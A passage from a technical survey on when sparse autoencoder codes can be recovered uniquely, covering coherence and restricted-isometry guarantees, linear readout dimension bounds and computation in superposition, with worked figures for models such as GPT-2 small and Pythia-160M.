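3. Find the strengths of all the atoms picked so far that rebuild the activation as closely as possible.
4. Subtract that reconstruction from the activation to get a new residual, and return to step 2 until there are k atoms.

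Plain matching pursuit skips the refitting in step 3 and subtracts only the newest atom's contribution. Refitting makes the residual orthogonal to every atom already picked, so OMP never picks the same atom twice.

The threshold for OMP comes from comparing the readings of active and inactive atoms. Suppose k atoms are active and the strongest has strength 1. Its reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each other active atom subtracts at most μ. An inactive atom's reading is at most kμ. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, the strongest atom's reading is larger than any inactive atom's, so OMP picks an active atom. The new residual is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument repeats until OMP has found them all.

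For basis pursuit, let v be the difference between the true code and another code that gives the same activation, and let V be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The atoms weighted by v add up to zero. Taking the inner product of that sum with atom i gives |vᵢ| ≤ μ(V − |vᵢ|), so |vᵢ| ≤ μV/(1 + μ). If μ < 1/(2k − 1), the absolute values of any k entries therefore add up to less than V/2. Moving from the true code to the other code lowers the sum of absolute strengths by less than V/2 on the k active atoms and raises it by more than V/2 on the rest, so the total increases.

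For three atoms at 120°, μ is 1/2 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. If the true strengths are 1, 0.4 and 0, as in the first section, basis pursuit instead returns 0.6, 0 and −0.4, which produce the same activation with a smaller sum of absolute values. But if strengths cannot be negative, as in an SAE with a ReLU, this solution is not allowed and basis pursuit recovers the true strengths.

### GPT-2 small with 32 active atoms

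In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, aiming for 32 active atoms per token. For k = 32, the guarantee requires coherence μ < 1/63, or about 0.016. By the Welch bound, any dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.035, so the guarantee cannot apply.

Solving the condition for k gives k < (1/μ + 1)/2. At the Welch minimum the right side is 14.7, so even for an ideal dictionary the guarantee holds only up to k = 14. For the guarantee to hold at k = 32, an ideal dictionary in 768 dimensions could have at most 952 atoms, and one with 16,384 atoms would need about 3,200 dimensions.

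Ordinary dictionaries do much worse than ideal ones. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.21, which limits k to 2. A single pair with a cosine of 1/3 or more limits k to 1, regardless of the other pairs.

Recovery can succeed even when the certificate fails. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random atoms, with k = 40 active at a time. For a dictionary of that size, the coherence guarantee cannot extend beyond k = 15, and for random atoms it typically stops at k = 3. They trained SAEs from different random starts and ran OMP on each learned dictionary. With their most expressive encoder, the active sets from two runs had an overlap of 0.997 (shared atoms divided by all atoms used in either run). This overlap does not measure agreement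 with the true codes, but the SAEs also reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, and two runs are unlikely to agree so closely on a wrong answer.

Tropp also gives finer tests. One uses the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), which is the largest total absolute overlap between one atom and k others. Both algorithms succeed if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. Suppose every atom overlaps one neighbour by 0.3 and all the others by 0.035. Coherence alone then guarantees recovery only up to k = 2, while cumulative coherence guarantees it up to k = 7.

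Another test applies to one active set at a time. For each inactive atom, an analyst finds the weights with which the active atoms best approximate it and adds up their absolute values. If every total is below 1, both algorithms recover every code on that active set. By a rough normal approximation, a typical set of 16 atoms from a random dictionary of the GPT-2 size passes and a typical set of 32 fails. An analyst can run this test on the active sets that occur in real text, where a close pair of atoms matters only on tokens that activate at least one of the two.

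### Noise, unequal strengths and the SAE's own encoder

With noise, recovery is only approximate. Noise of length at most ε shifts each reading by at most ε, so by the argument above OMP still picks the right k atoms if every active strength exceeds

2ε / (1 − (2k − 1)μ).

The vector of recovered strengths is then within ε/√(1 − (k − 1)μ) of the true one. For an ideal dictionary of the GPT-2 size, every strength must be at least about six times the noise when ten atoms are active, and 41 times when 14 are active. Basis pursuit allows for noise by permitting any code that rebuilds the activation to within ε, and under suitable conditions its error is also at most proportional to ε.

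For an SAE, the noise includes everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An ordinary SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M, with 40 active atoms, had a squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so the residual has a length of about 0.41. If the active atoms are nearly at right angles, their strengths average roughly 0.14. The guarantee would require every strength to exceed 0.8, even if no atoms overlapped.

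Tropp also bounded OMP's error on activations that no k atoms rebuild exactly. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the reconstruction error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error that any k atoms could achieve. With every overlap at 0.035, this condition holds for up to nine atoms, and the factor for nine is 7.4. If the best nine atoms left an error of 20% of the activation's length, the bound would be 148%, which is vacuous because an all-zero code has an error of only 100%.

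The threshold 1/(2k − 1) is the best possible for arbitrary codes, since both algorithms fail on some dictionaries with exactly that coherence when all the strengths in the code are equal. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, proved that OMP needs only μ < 1/k if each strength is more than twice the next largest. For the ideal GPT-2 dictionary, this raises the limit on k from 14 to 28, which is still below 32. At 28, their condition would also make the largest strength about 33 million times the smallest. Unequal strengths do not help basis pursuit, whose success depends only on which atoms are active and the signs of their coefficients.

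An ordinary SAE uses neither algorithm to compute its codes. Its encoder takes a reading for every atom at once and keeps the large ones, without subtracting anything. If each reading is the activation's inner product with the atom itself, unequal strengths make recovery harder, because interference from a strong atom can exceed the reading of a weak one. Guaranteeing recovery by comparing readings then requires μ to be below 1/(2k − 1) times the ratio of the weakest active strength to the strongest. To avoid this weakness, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit.

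The difference between decoders also limits what a theorem can establish about a trained SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that vary along a curve, such as the days of the week around a circle. They prove that if k atoms span the space containing the curve, μ is below 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is low, then an idealized sparse decoder represents the whole curve with a fixed group of k atoms. The theorem does not cover the trained encoder, and they find that in practice SAEs often use many atoms that each respond to part of a curve. Such atoms can overlap heavily. For example, if 12 atoms are spread evenly around a circle, neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

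### Restricted isometry and random dictionaries

A dictionary A has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. Equivalently, the Gram matrix of every group of k atoms has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

Recovery theorems often use order 2k, because the difference between two codes with k active atoms each can have 2k nonzero entries. If δ is below 1 at that order, no two such codes give the same activation. Efficient recovery needs a smaller constant. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) quotes the result that basis pursuit recovers every code with k active atoms if δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.414.

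Random dictionaries satisfy RIP with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). The reason is a count of everything that could go wrong. For one fixed code, the chance that ‖Az‖² misses ‖z‖² by more than the share δ is at most about e^(−cδ²d), for some constant c. Each group of k atoms allows infinitely many codes, but checking about Cᵏ well-spread ones is enough, for another constant C, because nearby codes give activations of similar length. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ groups, where e is about 2.718. The chance of any failure is therefore at most about

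(em/k)ᵏ × Cᵏ × e^(−cδ²d),

which is tiny when d is large compared with k log(m/k). The coherence guarantee needs d to grow as 4k² for a wide dictionary, because μ is then at least about 1/√d.

A perfectly random dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 32 active would also fail the condition in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Although k log(m/k) is only about 200, the constants raise the number of dimensions required. For a typical group of 64 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues run from about 0.5 to 1.65, which gives a δ of about 0.65, and the worst group could only raise it. Even typical groups would need nearly 1,800 dimensions to meet the 0.414 limit. OMP nevertheless appeared to succeed on random atoms in the synthetic experiment, with 40 active.

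### The difficulty of checking a given dictionary

At k = 32, checking every group of atoms in the GPT-2 dictionary means computing eigenvalues for about 10⁹⁹ groups. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that testing RIP is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work for every matrix unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

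Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some k columns of a matrix are linearly dependent, which Tillmann and Pfetsch proved NP-hard. If k columns are dependent, some nonzero code with at most k active atoms produces an activation of zero, which violates RIP for every δ below 1. If no k columns are dependent and the entries are integers of limited size, the eigenvalues for every set of k columns exceed a tiny positive number computable in advance. After rescaling, the matrix then satisfies RIP for a δ just below 1. An efficient RIP test would therefore also solve the dependence problem.

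Tillmann and Pfetsch independently proved that RIP is hard to certify. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to every δ between 0 and 1, even for approximate answers. It leaves open how hard the problem is for typical random matrices.

These results do not rule out a proof of RIP for a particular dictionary. Coherence gives one when k is small, because the eigenvalues for k atoms differ from 1 by at most (k − 1)μ. For the ideal GPT-2 dictionary, combining this bound with the 0.414 limit guarantees recovery up to k = 6, while the direct coherence guarantee reaches k = 14. Disproving RIP can be much easier, because one group of atoms that violates it is enough. For example, two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 have eigenvalues 0.1 and 1.9, so δ is at least 0.9 at every order from 2 upwards.

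Treating a trained dictionary as random does not remove the need for the check. The random-matrix theorem gives a probability over random draws of the matrix, but training fits the atoms to activations. Borobia and colleagues tested 40 released matrices and found that in every one, the atoms shared the dimensions less evenly than those of random matrices. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they need two atoms to represent both directions along a line.

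A pair of nearly opposite atoms pushes μ close to 1 but may do little harm. If both atoms are active, lowering their strengths by the same amount barely changes the activation and reduces the sum of strengths. Using both therefore offers no advantage in basis pursuit restricted to positive strengths. Two nearly identical atoms do cause a problem, because replacing one with the other barely changes the activation or the sum of strengths.

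### Restricted isometry on observed combinations

Nelson and colleagues make RIP measurable by ignoring combinations of atoms that do not occur. Their approximate RIP requires that, for essentially every pair of independent inputs from the data distribution, the eigenvalues for the union of the two active sets lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

Their main theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy this condition. If the reconstruction errors are small enough, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes nearly match, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The theorem also requires that the active sets vary enough to isolate each atom and that the strengths vary in every direction within an active set. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof checker, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak, and replaced it. Lean now verifies the final error bounds,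 but an ordinary written proof shows that the new assumption provides the variety of codes those bounds need.

For 40 active atoms and activations of length 1, the theorem applies only if the error is at most about 1/150, even when δ is zero. The SAEs trained on Pythia have errors of about 0.4, so the theorem does not guarantee their stability.

A second theorem shows that a stable dictionary can still leave the codes ambiguous. With two active atoms, the construction fits in a plane and can use the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two encoders that share this dictionary can therefore each reconstruct the activation exactly from two atoms without having an active atom in common. The general construction places the entire dictionary in k dimensions. At the size of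 the Pythia SAEs, all 4,096 atoms would lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, so the theorem does not show that ambiguity is common.

To measure approximate RIP, Nelson and colleagues replace δ with the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. For a set of atoms, this score equals the sum of squared overlaps between distinct atoms, counting each pair twice, divided by the number of atoms. They compute it on the 80 atoms with the largest readings for an input, which is twice the number of active atoms, because these are likely to interfere most. Random atoms score about 79/768, or 0.10.

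They compared four designs on Pythia-160M, training each more than once from different random starts. TopK is the ordinary SAE, and AbsTopK also allows negative strengths. iSAE adds the score to the training loss as a penalty, and iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one.

| Design | Score | Squared error | Atom similarity between runs | Active-set overlap, SAE encoder | Active-set overlap, OMP |
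|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The penalty brought the score close to that of random atoms and made OMP's codes more stable, even though the dictionaries matched slightly less well. This supports the claim that the stability of codes depends on more than the stability of atoms. But the SAE's own encoder became less stable. Two runs shared roughly 31 of 40 active atoms without the penalty and 28 with it. On the vision model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the encoder's overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder, which was nearly perfect on synthetic data, had the least stable codes on both real models.

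A low score does not imply a small δ. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the score is about 0.10 and δ is about 0.75. If two of the 80 atoms are identical and all other pairs are orthogonal, the score falls to 0.025, but the identical pair raises δ to 1.

Checking only observed combinations also weakens the original guarantee. Full RIP rules out every rival code with k active atoms, whereas approximate RIP rules out only those whose active sets the encoder produces. Some other group of 40 atoms could therefore rebuild an activation equally well, and OMP or basis pursuit could return it. Nelson and colleagues warn that the stability may not extend to inputs outside the training distribution. A sample can also miss rare combinations within that distribution. If 10,000 independent pairs of inputs show no violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still 0.03%.

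### Measured coherence of SAE decoders

The guarantee depends on the maximum overlap between atoms, but published measurements of SAE decoders often give an average, which is only a lower bound on the maximum. In the ordinary Pythia SAE, a score of 0.183 on sets of 80 atoms implies a root-mean-square overlap of 0.048, so at least one pair overlaps by at least that much. The median cosine of 0.144 in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* similarly implies that at least one pair in the narrower Gemini SAE reaches that value.

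| Model and source | Atoms | Basis for the limit | Coherence, at least | Guarantee covers at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, block 8 (Deshpande) | 16,384 | Welch bound | 0.035 | k = 14 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 12 (Nelson and colleagues) | 4,096 | Measured score | 0.048 | k = 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 (Miller and colleagues) | 65,536 | Welch bound | 0.020 | k = 24 |
| Gemini (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) | 32,768 | Measured median cosine | 0.144 | k = 3 |

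The true coherence of each dictionary may be far higher. The limits already exclude the GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs, which use about 32 and 40 active atoms. They do not exclude the Gemma SAE, which uses 20 and would need a coherence below 0.026, but random atoms of that size typically reach about 0.13. Miller and colleagues also found that the atoms overlapped most when training did not penalize overlap.

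Costa and colleagues plotted cumulative coherence for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among the ordinary designs, ReLU SAEs had the most coherent dictionaries and TopK SAEs the least. The matching-pursuit SAE had a more coherent dictionary than any of them, but the atoms it used together were less coherent. In an appendix figure caption, they report the same pattern for four large vision models, but they describe the reverse in the accompanying text.

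Anyone with the decoder weights can compute μ directly by normalizing the atoms and taking all their inner products in blocks. Recording the largest positive and most negative cosines separately is useful because nearly identical atoms make positive codes ambiguous, while nearly opposite atoms usually do not.

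## How many dimensions each kind of decoder needs

A layer needs between about k log m and about k² log m dimensions for m features of which at most k are active at once, depending on the published theorem. With 50 active features, the two differ by a factor of 50. Shi and colleagues note that bounds that seem to conflict often differ in the class of decoder, the distribution of feature strengths or the permitted error. Bounds can also differ in whether they hold for every set of k features or only for most sets, and this difference accounts for much of the gap.

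In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with either sign equally likely. When 50 features are active at strength 1, the interference when reading another feature is the sum of 50 such overlaps. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the sum is typically √50 × 0.016, or 0.11. If all 50 have the same sign, the sum is 0.78. For k active features, the number of dimensions d must grow in proportion to k to keep the typical sum below a fixed error, and as k² to keep the worst sum below it.

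### One linear map for every input

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that inner products with fixed readout vectors recover the strengths. Garg and colleagues require both, with every reading within ε of the true strength, for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that d on the order of k² log m is enough and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. With basis pursuit as the decoder, order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery, so requiring a linear readout increases the number of dimensions needed by nearly a factor of k.

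The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random atoms whose entries are all ±1/√d. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, two given atoms overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). This is less than 1 once d reaches 4 ln m/μ², so some dictionary in that many dimensions has no overlap above μ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference from k active features below ε and gives d = 4k² ln m/ε².

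The lower bound has to rule out every readout, including those whose vectors differ from the atoms. It therefore concerns M, the second section's table of how each reading responds to each atom. Its rank is at most d, and here its diagonal entries lie within ε of 1. If some row had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value, at least k of them would share a sign, and activating those k features would produce a false reading above ε. The proof shows that such a row must exist when d is too small:

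1. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix close to the identity cannot have low rank. If an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than η, its rank is at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)), for η between 1/√n and 1/2.
2. Take any r = m/(4k + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns of M. If d is below Alon's bound for η of about ε/k, the group must contain a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k.
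3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each such pair. Every group of r points then contains at least one line, and Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines.
4. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of M. The average row therefore has at least m/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k large entries, and some row has at least that many.

This argument does not depend on how much the atoms overlap. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which every pair of atoms has a cosine close to 1 and a linear map still reads every feature to within ε. They add one long vector to all the atoms and another to all the readout vectors, choosing the two to be nearly orthogonal to each other and to the original vectors. This makes the atoms nearly parallel but hardly changes the readings. A certificate computed from the atoms would show very high overlap in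 such a dictionary. The readings are sensitive to noise, however, because the readout vectors are long. If the cosines are 0.9 and the atoms have length 1, the readout vectors have a length of about 10. When atoms and readout vectors all have length close to 1 and ε is small, the atoms must be nearly orthogonal.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear decoder does not change how the required number of dimensions scales. For on-or-off features, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any linear readout followed by a bias and an increasing activation function. The bound still holds because such a decoder can separate "on" from "off" only if the linear readout already does.

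Their lower bound for strengths applies only if the error limit ε exceeds √5 × k^1.5/√m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. With 50 active features out of 100,000, ε must exceed 2.5, but a decoder that always returns zero has an error of at most 1. For the bound to apply at an error limit of 1/2, still with 50 active features, the total would have to be more than 2.5 million.

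The Welch bound covers the smaller case. Divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, so that every gain is 1. Some row then has squared cross-talk of at least m/d − 1. But the accuracy requirement forces any k off-diagonal entries of that row to have absolute values that sum to less than t = ε/(1 − ε). If m − 1 is at least k², a row can have the most squared cross-talk within this limit when all its entries equal t/k, so

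m/d − 1 < t²(m − 1)/k².

For 50 active features out of 100,000, keeping all errors below 0.1 therefore takes at least 67,000 dimensions, and keeping them below 0.25 takes at least 18,000. In 4,096 dimensions, no linear map can keep all errors below 0.43.

### A fixed active set and random directions

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops the requirement that one dictionary work for every active set. Vompa fixes the active set first and then draws the feature directions uniformly at random. The strengths may follow any distribution that is independent of the directions and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The decoder reads each feature with its own atom. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

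d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The proof shows that the interference in one reading has tails no heavier than a normal variable with variance k/d, then sums the failure probabilities of the m readings. Extending this argument to every active set would mean summing over roughly (em/k)ᵏ sets, which would replace ln m with about k ln(m/k) and bring back the factor of k².

The probability in this theorem is over both random dictionaries and strengths. If δ is 1% and all active features have strength 1, a random dictionary fails on 1% of active sets on average, so at least 90% of random dictionaries fail on no more than 10% of sets. Text might still activate the failing sets more often than chance, because training shapes both the directions and which features are active together.

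Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 atoms and up to 512 dimensions. A normal approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The simulated directions were random, as the theorem assumes, so the agreement supports the formula but not its application to a trained network.

The analysis also separates errors on active features from errors on inactive ones, which matters when choosing a threshold. Suppose 50 of 100,000 on-or-off features are active in 4,096 random dimensions. By the normal approximation, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 0.3 errors per activation, nearly all of them false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the total to about 0.01. Misses become more likely, but the drop in false positives outweighs them because there are about 2,000 inactive features for every active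 one.

### A bias and a ReLU for a given dictionary

Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the opposite choice about what is random. They fix the dictionary and let each feature be on with probability p, independently of the others. The decoder is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the atoms and x is the on-or-off code. The bias for each feature is −1/2 minus that feature's average interference. With atoms of length 1, the decoder identifies exactly the right features with probability at least 1 − δ if

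p ≤ (1/Λ) × (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6),

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and μ is the coherence. For a tight frame, Λ is m/d, so the expected number of active features, pm, can be of order d/log m as long as μ is small compared with 1/log m.

An analyst can compute Λ and μ for a specific dictionary, whereas Vompa's theorem covers only dictionaries drawn at random. The theorem that uses Λ and μ is again limited by μ, which must be below 0.045 for 100,000 atoms and a failure probability of 1%. Among that many random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.10, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such a dictionary, even though a threshold typically makes very few errors. It also assumes that features are active independently, which is doubtful for real text.

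For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test. Some choice of bias makes the decoder identify every set of up to k active features if and only if every atom satisfies

(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < 1.

The test compares two extreme readings of a feature. While the feature is off, up to k others can raise its reading, and while it is on, up to k − 1 others can lower it. If its atom has fewer overlaps of the relevant sign, only those count. A fixed bias works only if the highest "off" reading stays below the lowest "on" reading.

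In the triangle of vectors at 120°, every overlap is −1/2. For k = 2 the two sums are 0 and 1/2, so the dictionary passes. For k = 3 they are 0 and 1, so it fails. Reversing w₁ to (−1, 0) changes its overlap with each of the other two vectors to +1/2. For k = 1 its sums are then 1/2 and 0, so it passes, as do the other two atoms. For k = 2 its sums are 1 and 0, so the dictionary fails. This happens because w₂ + w₃ is also (−1, 0), so features 2 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 1 alone. Both dictionaries have a coherence of 1/2 and a total squared overlap of 1.5, so any bound based on squared overlap is the same for both, even though the first handles two active features and the second handles only one.

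The test assumes that every active feature has the same strength. The triangle passes the test for k = 2, but the ReLU in the first section lost the weaker feature when the strengths were 1 and 0.4.

Running the test on a wide dictionary only requires sorting each row of the Gram matrix. The test's left side is never larger than the sum of cumulative coherences in Tropp's test, so any dictionary that passes Tropp's test also passes this one. For on-or-off features, the one-step decoder therefore works whenever Tropp's test guarantees that basis pursuit works.

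Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for an equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 atoms, the largest k is 1/μ rounded up, then halved and rounded down. If such a frame existed with 100,000 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the limit would be 33. Their theorem for random Gaussian dictionaries guarantees only k = 3 at that size, with 90% probability. A rough normal approximation puts the true limit at about seven.

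### Encoders that take several steps

Vompa argues that ordinary SAEs are subject to the limits of linear accessibility, citing Garg and colleagues' result that an increasing activation function adds little capacity. The argument holds for an encoder with a ReLU and a fixed bias, but it does not follow directly for a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest readings and so in effect uses a different threshold for each input.

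Vompa built IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, to go beyond a single step. It starts from a TopK code, subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, and takes the inner product of the remainder with every atom. It then adds a learned fraction of these values to the code, keeps the k largest entries, and repeats. Vompa compared it with a TopK SAE and with the matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues. Each SAE had 32 active atoms, was four times as wide as the activation, and was trained three times. "Added loss" is how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

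| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 steps | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Four extra steps halved the added loss on CLIP, an image model, but made no clear difference on Qwen, a language model, where further steps increased the loss. Matching pursuit did best on both models, using as much compute as 16 IHT steps. Vompa attributes the Qwen results to a few strengths being far larger than the rest, which suits a method that removes the strongest atom first. Variance explained was about 0.999 for every encoder on Qwen, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

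### Fifty active features out of 100,000

The table shows each scaling law evaluated at k = 50 and m = 100,000, with natural logarithms and no constants. Some of the constants are unknown, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude.

| Result | Decoder | Inputs covered | Permitted error | Dimensions grow as | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, sufficient | Basis pursuit | Every code | None | k log(m/k) | 380 |
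| Vompa, sufficient | Inner product with each atom | One active set, with high probability over random directions | ε per reading | k log m | 580 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, sufficient | ReLU with bias | Random on-or-off codes, with high probability | No wrong features | k log m | 580 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, equiangular tight frame | ReLU with bias | Every on-or-off code | No wrong features | k² | 2,500 |
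| Garg and colleagues, necessary | Any linear map | Every code | ε per reading | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 4,900 |
| Garg and colleagues, sufficient | Linear map | Every code | ε per reading | k² log m | 29,000 |

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, these values suggest that there are more than enough dimensions for basis pursuit and the high-probability guarantees, but too few for a linear map that must work for every input. With the known constants included, an error limit of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula requires 6,700 dimensions, more than the layer has. The guarantee for random codes requires 8,700, even with an equiangular tight frame, and the guarantee for every code requires 8,900 with the same frame. A bound that grows as k log m and one that grows as k² are therefore nearly equal at this size. The random construction of Garg and colleagues would need 460,000 dimensions,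 which makes it useless here because 100,000 would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

None of these sufficient conditions covers 4,096 dimensions, but decoding may still succeed there. With random directions and random active sets, the estimate of 0.01 errors per activation suggests that a simple threshold works well. The Welch argument shows that any linear readout with a threshold needs at least 2,300 dimensions to decode every on-or-off code. Whether such a readout can do so between 2,300 and 8,900 dimensions remains undecided.

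### Storing features and computing with them

All these decoders return m separate readings, but the next layer of a network has far fewer than m neurons. That layer has to combine stored features into new ones and store the results in superposition again. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that this computation takes far more neurons than storage does.

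Their lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network takes 100,000 input features and must compute 100,000 new ones, each of which is on when both features in a chosen input pair are on. There are about 5 billion possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 32 bits and specifying all 100,000 takes about 3.2 million. Different tasks need different parameters, so the parameters must hold about that many bits. A layer of d neurons with a square weight matrix has d² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, computing m′ features therefore takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, whatever the activation function. The bound has the same order even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. Storing m features can take only on the order of log m dimensions when few are active, so the gap between storing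 and computing features is exponential.

Adler and Shavit also construct error-free networks with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. When each input feature feeds only a few outputs, the construction gives every output its own random group of neurons and sends both of the output's inputs to that group. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero unless both inputs are on or another output's inputs interfere. Averaging over the group and applying a threshold removes the interference. The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log m, which is more than 10¹⁷ for k = 50.

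Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require a linear readout of every feature to be within ε of its true value. They show that a threshold separating "on" from "off" is not enough for later computation, because two features may each be separable this way even though no single further layer can make their conjunction separable. Since errors grow from layer to layer, they add layers that reduce the interference. A network of width d can then compute sparse logical circuits about d^1.5 features wide, up to logarithmic factors, compared with nearly d² for Adler and Shavit. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to Adler and Shavit's use of a threshold after each stage. Ignoring constants, the two limits for d = 4,096 are about 260,000 and 2 million features.

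Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise conjunction of its sparse inputs linearly readable. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the probed feature.

If every output has its own neuron, the required dimension is again of order k log m. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact constants for reading all pairwise conjunctions from a random dictionary with one threshold unit per pair. When log k is negligible compared with log m, making the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero takes 16k log m dimensions with the threshold midway between one and two active inputs, and 4k log m with the best threshold. Making all outputs correct with probability approaching 1 takes 8k log m and 2k log m, respectively. Controlling the expected number takes more dimensions because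 one unusually high reading of an inactive feature can spoil its conjunctions with many active features. This happens rarely, but each occurrence adds many errors to the average.

For k = 50 and m = 100,000, the full formulas give about 12,300 and 9,000 dimensions for the expected count, and about 11,500 and 8,700 for getting all outputs correct. The largest of these four numbers is 1.4 times the smallest, compared with eight times in the limit.

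Small networks can learn to compute in superposition without an explicit construction. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with fewer neurons than features had to compute 100 features. It learned only half of them when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. A baseline that computed half the features exactly and added a constant to the other outputs had about 26 times the loss of the network that learned all 100.

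## Whether model activations meet the assumptions

Recovery theorems assume that an activation is a sum of k atoms from a known dictionary plus a little noise. For a language model, this requires five assumptions: a true dictionary exists, the fitted dictionary matches it, few features are active at once, the noise is small, and each feature is a single direction. The Welch bound needs none of these, but without the first two it applies only to the fitted dictionary.

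### The existence of a true dictionary

Activations alone cannot determine a unique dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) points out that if a dictionary A with strengths z gives the activations Az, then the dictionary AM with strengths M⁻¹z gives the same activations, for any invertible matrix M. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives.

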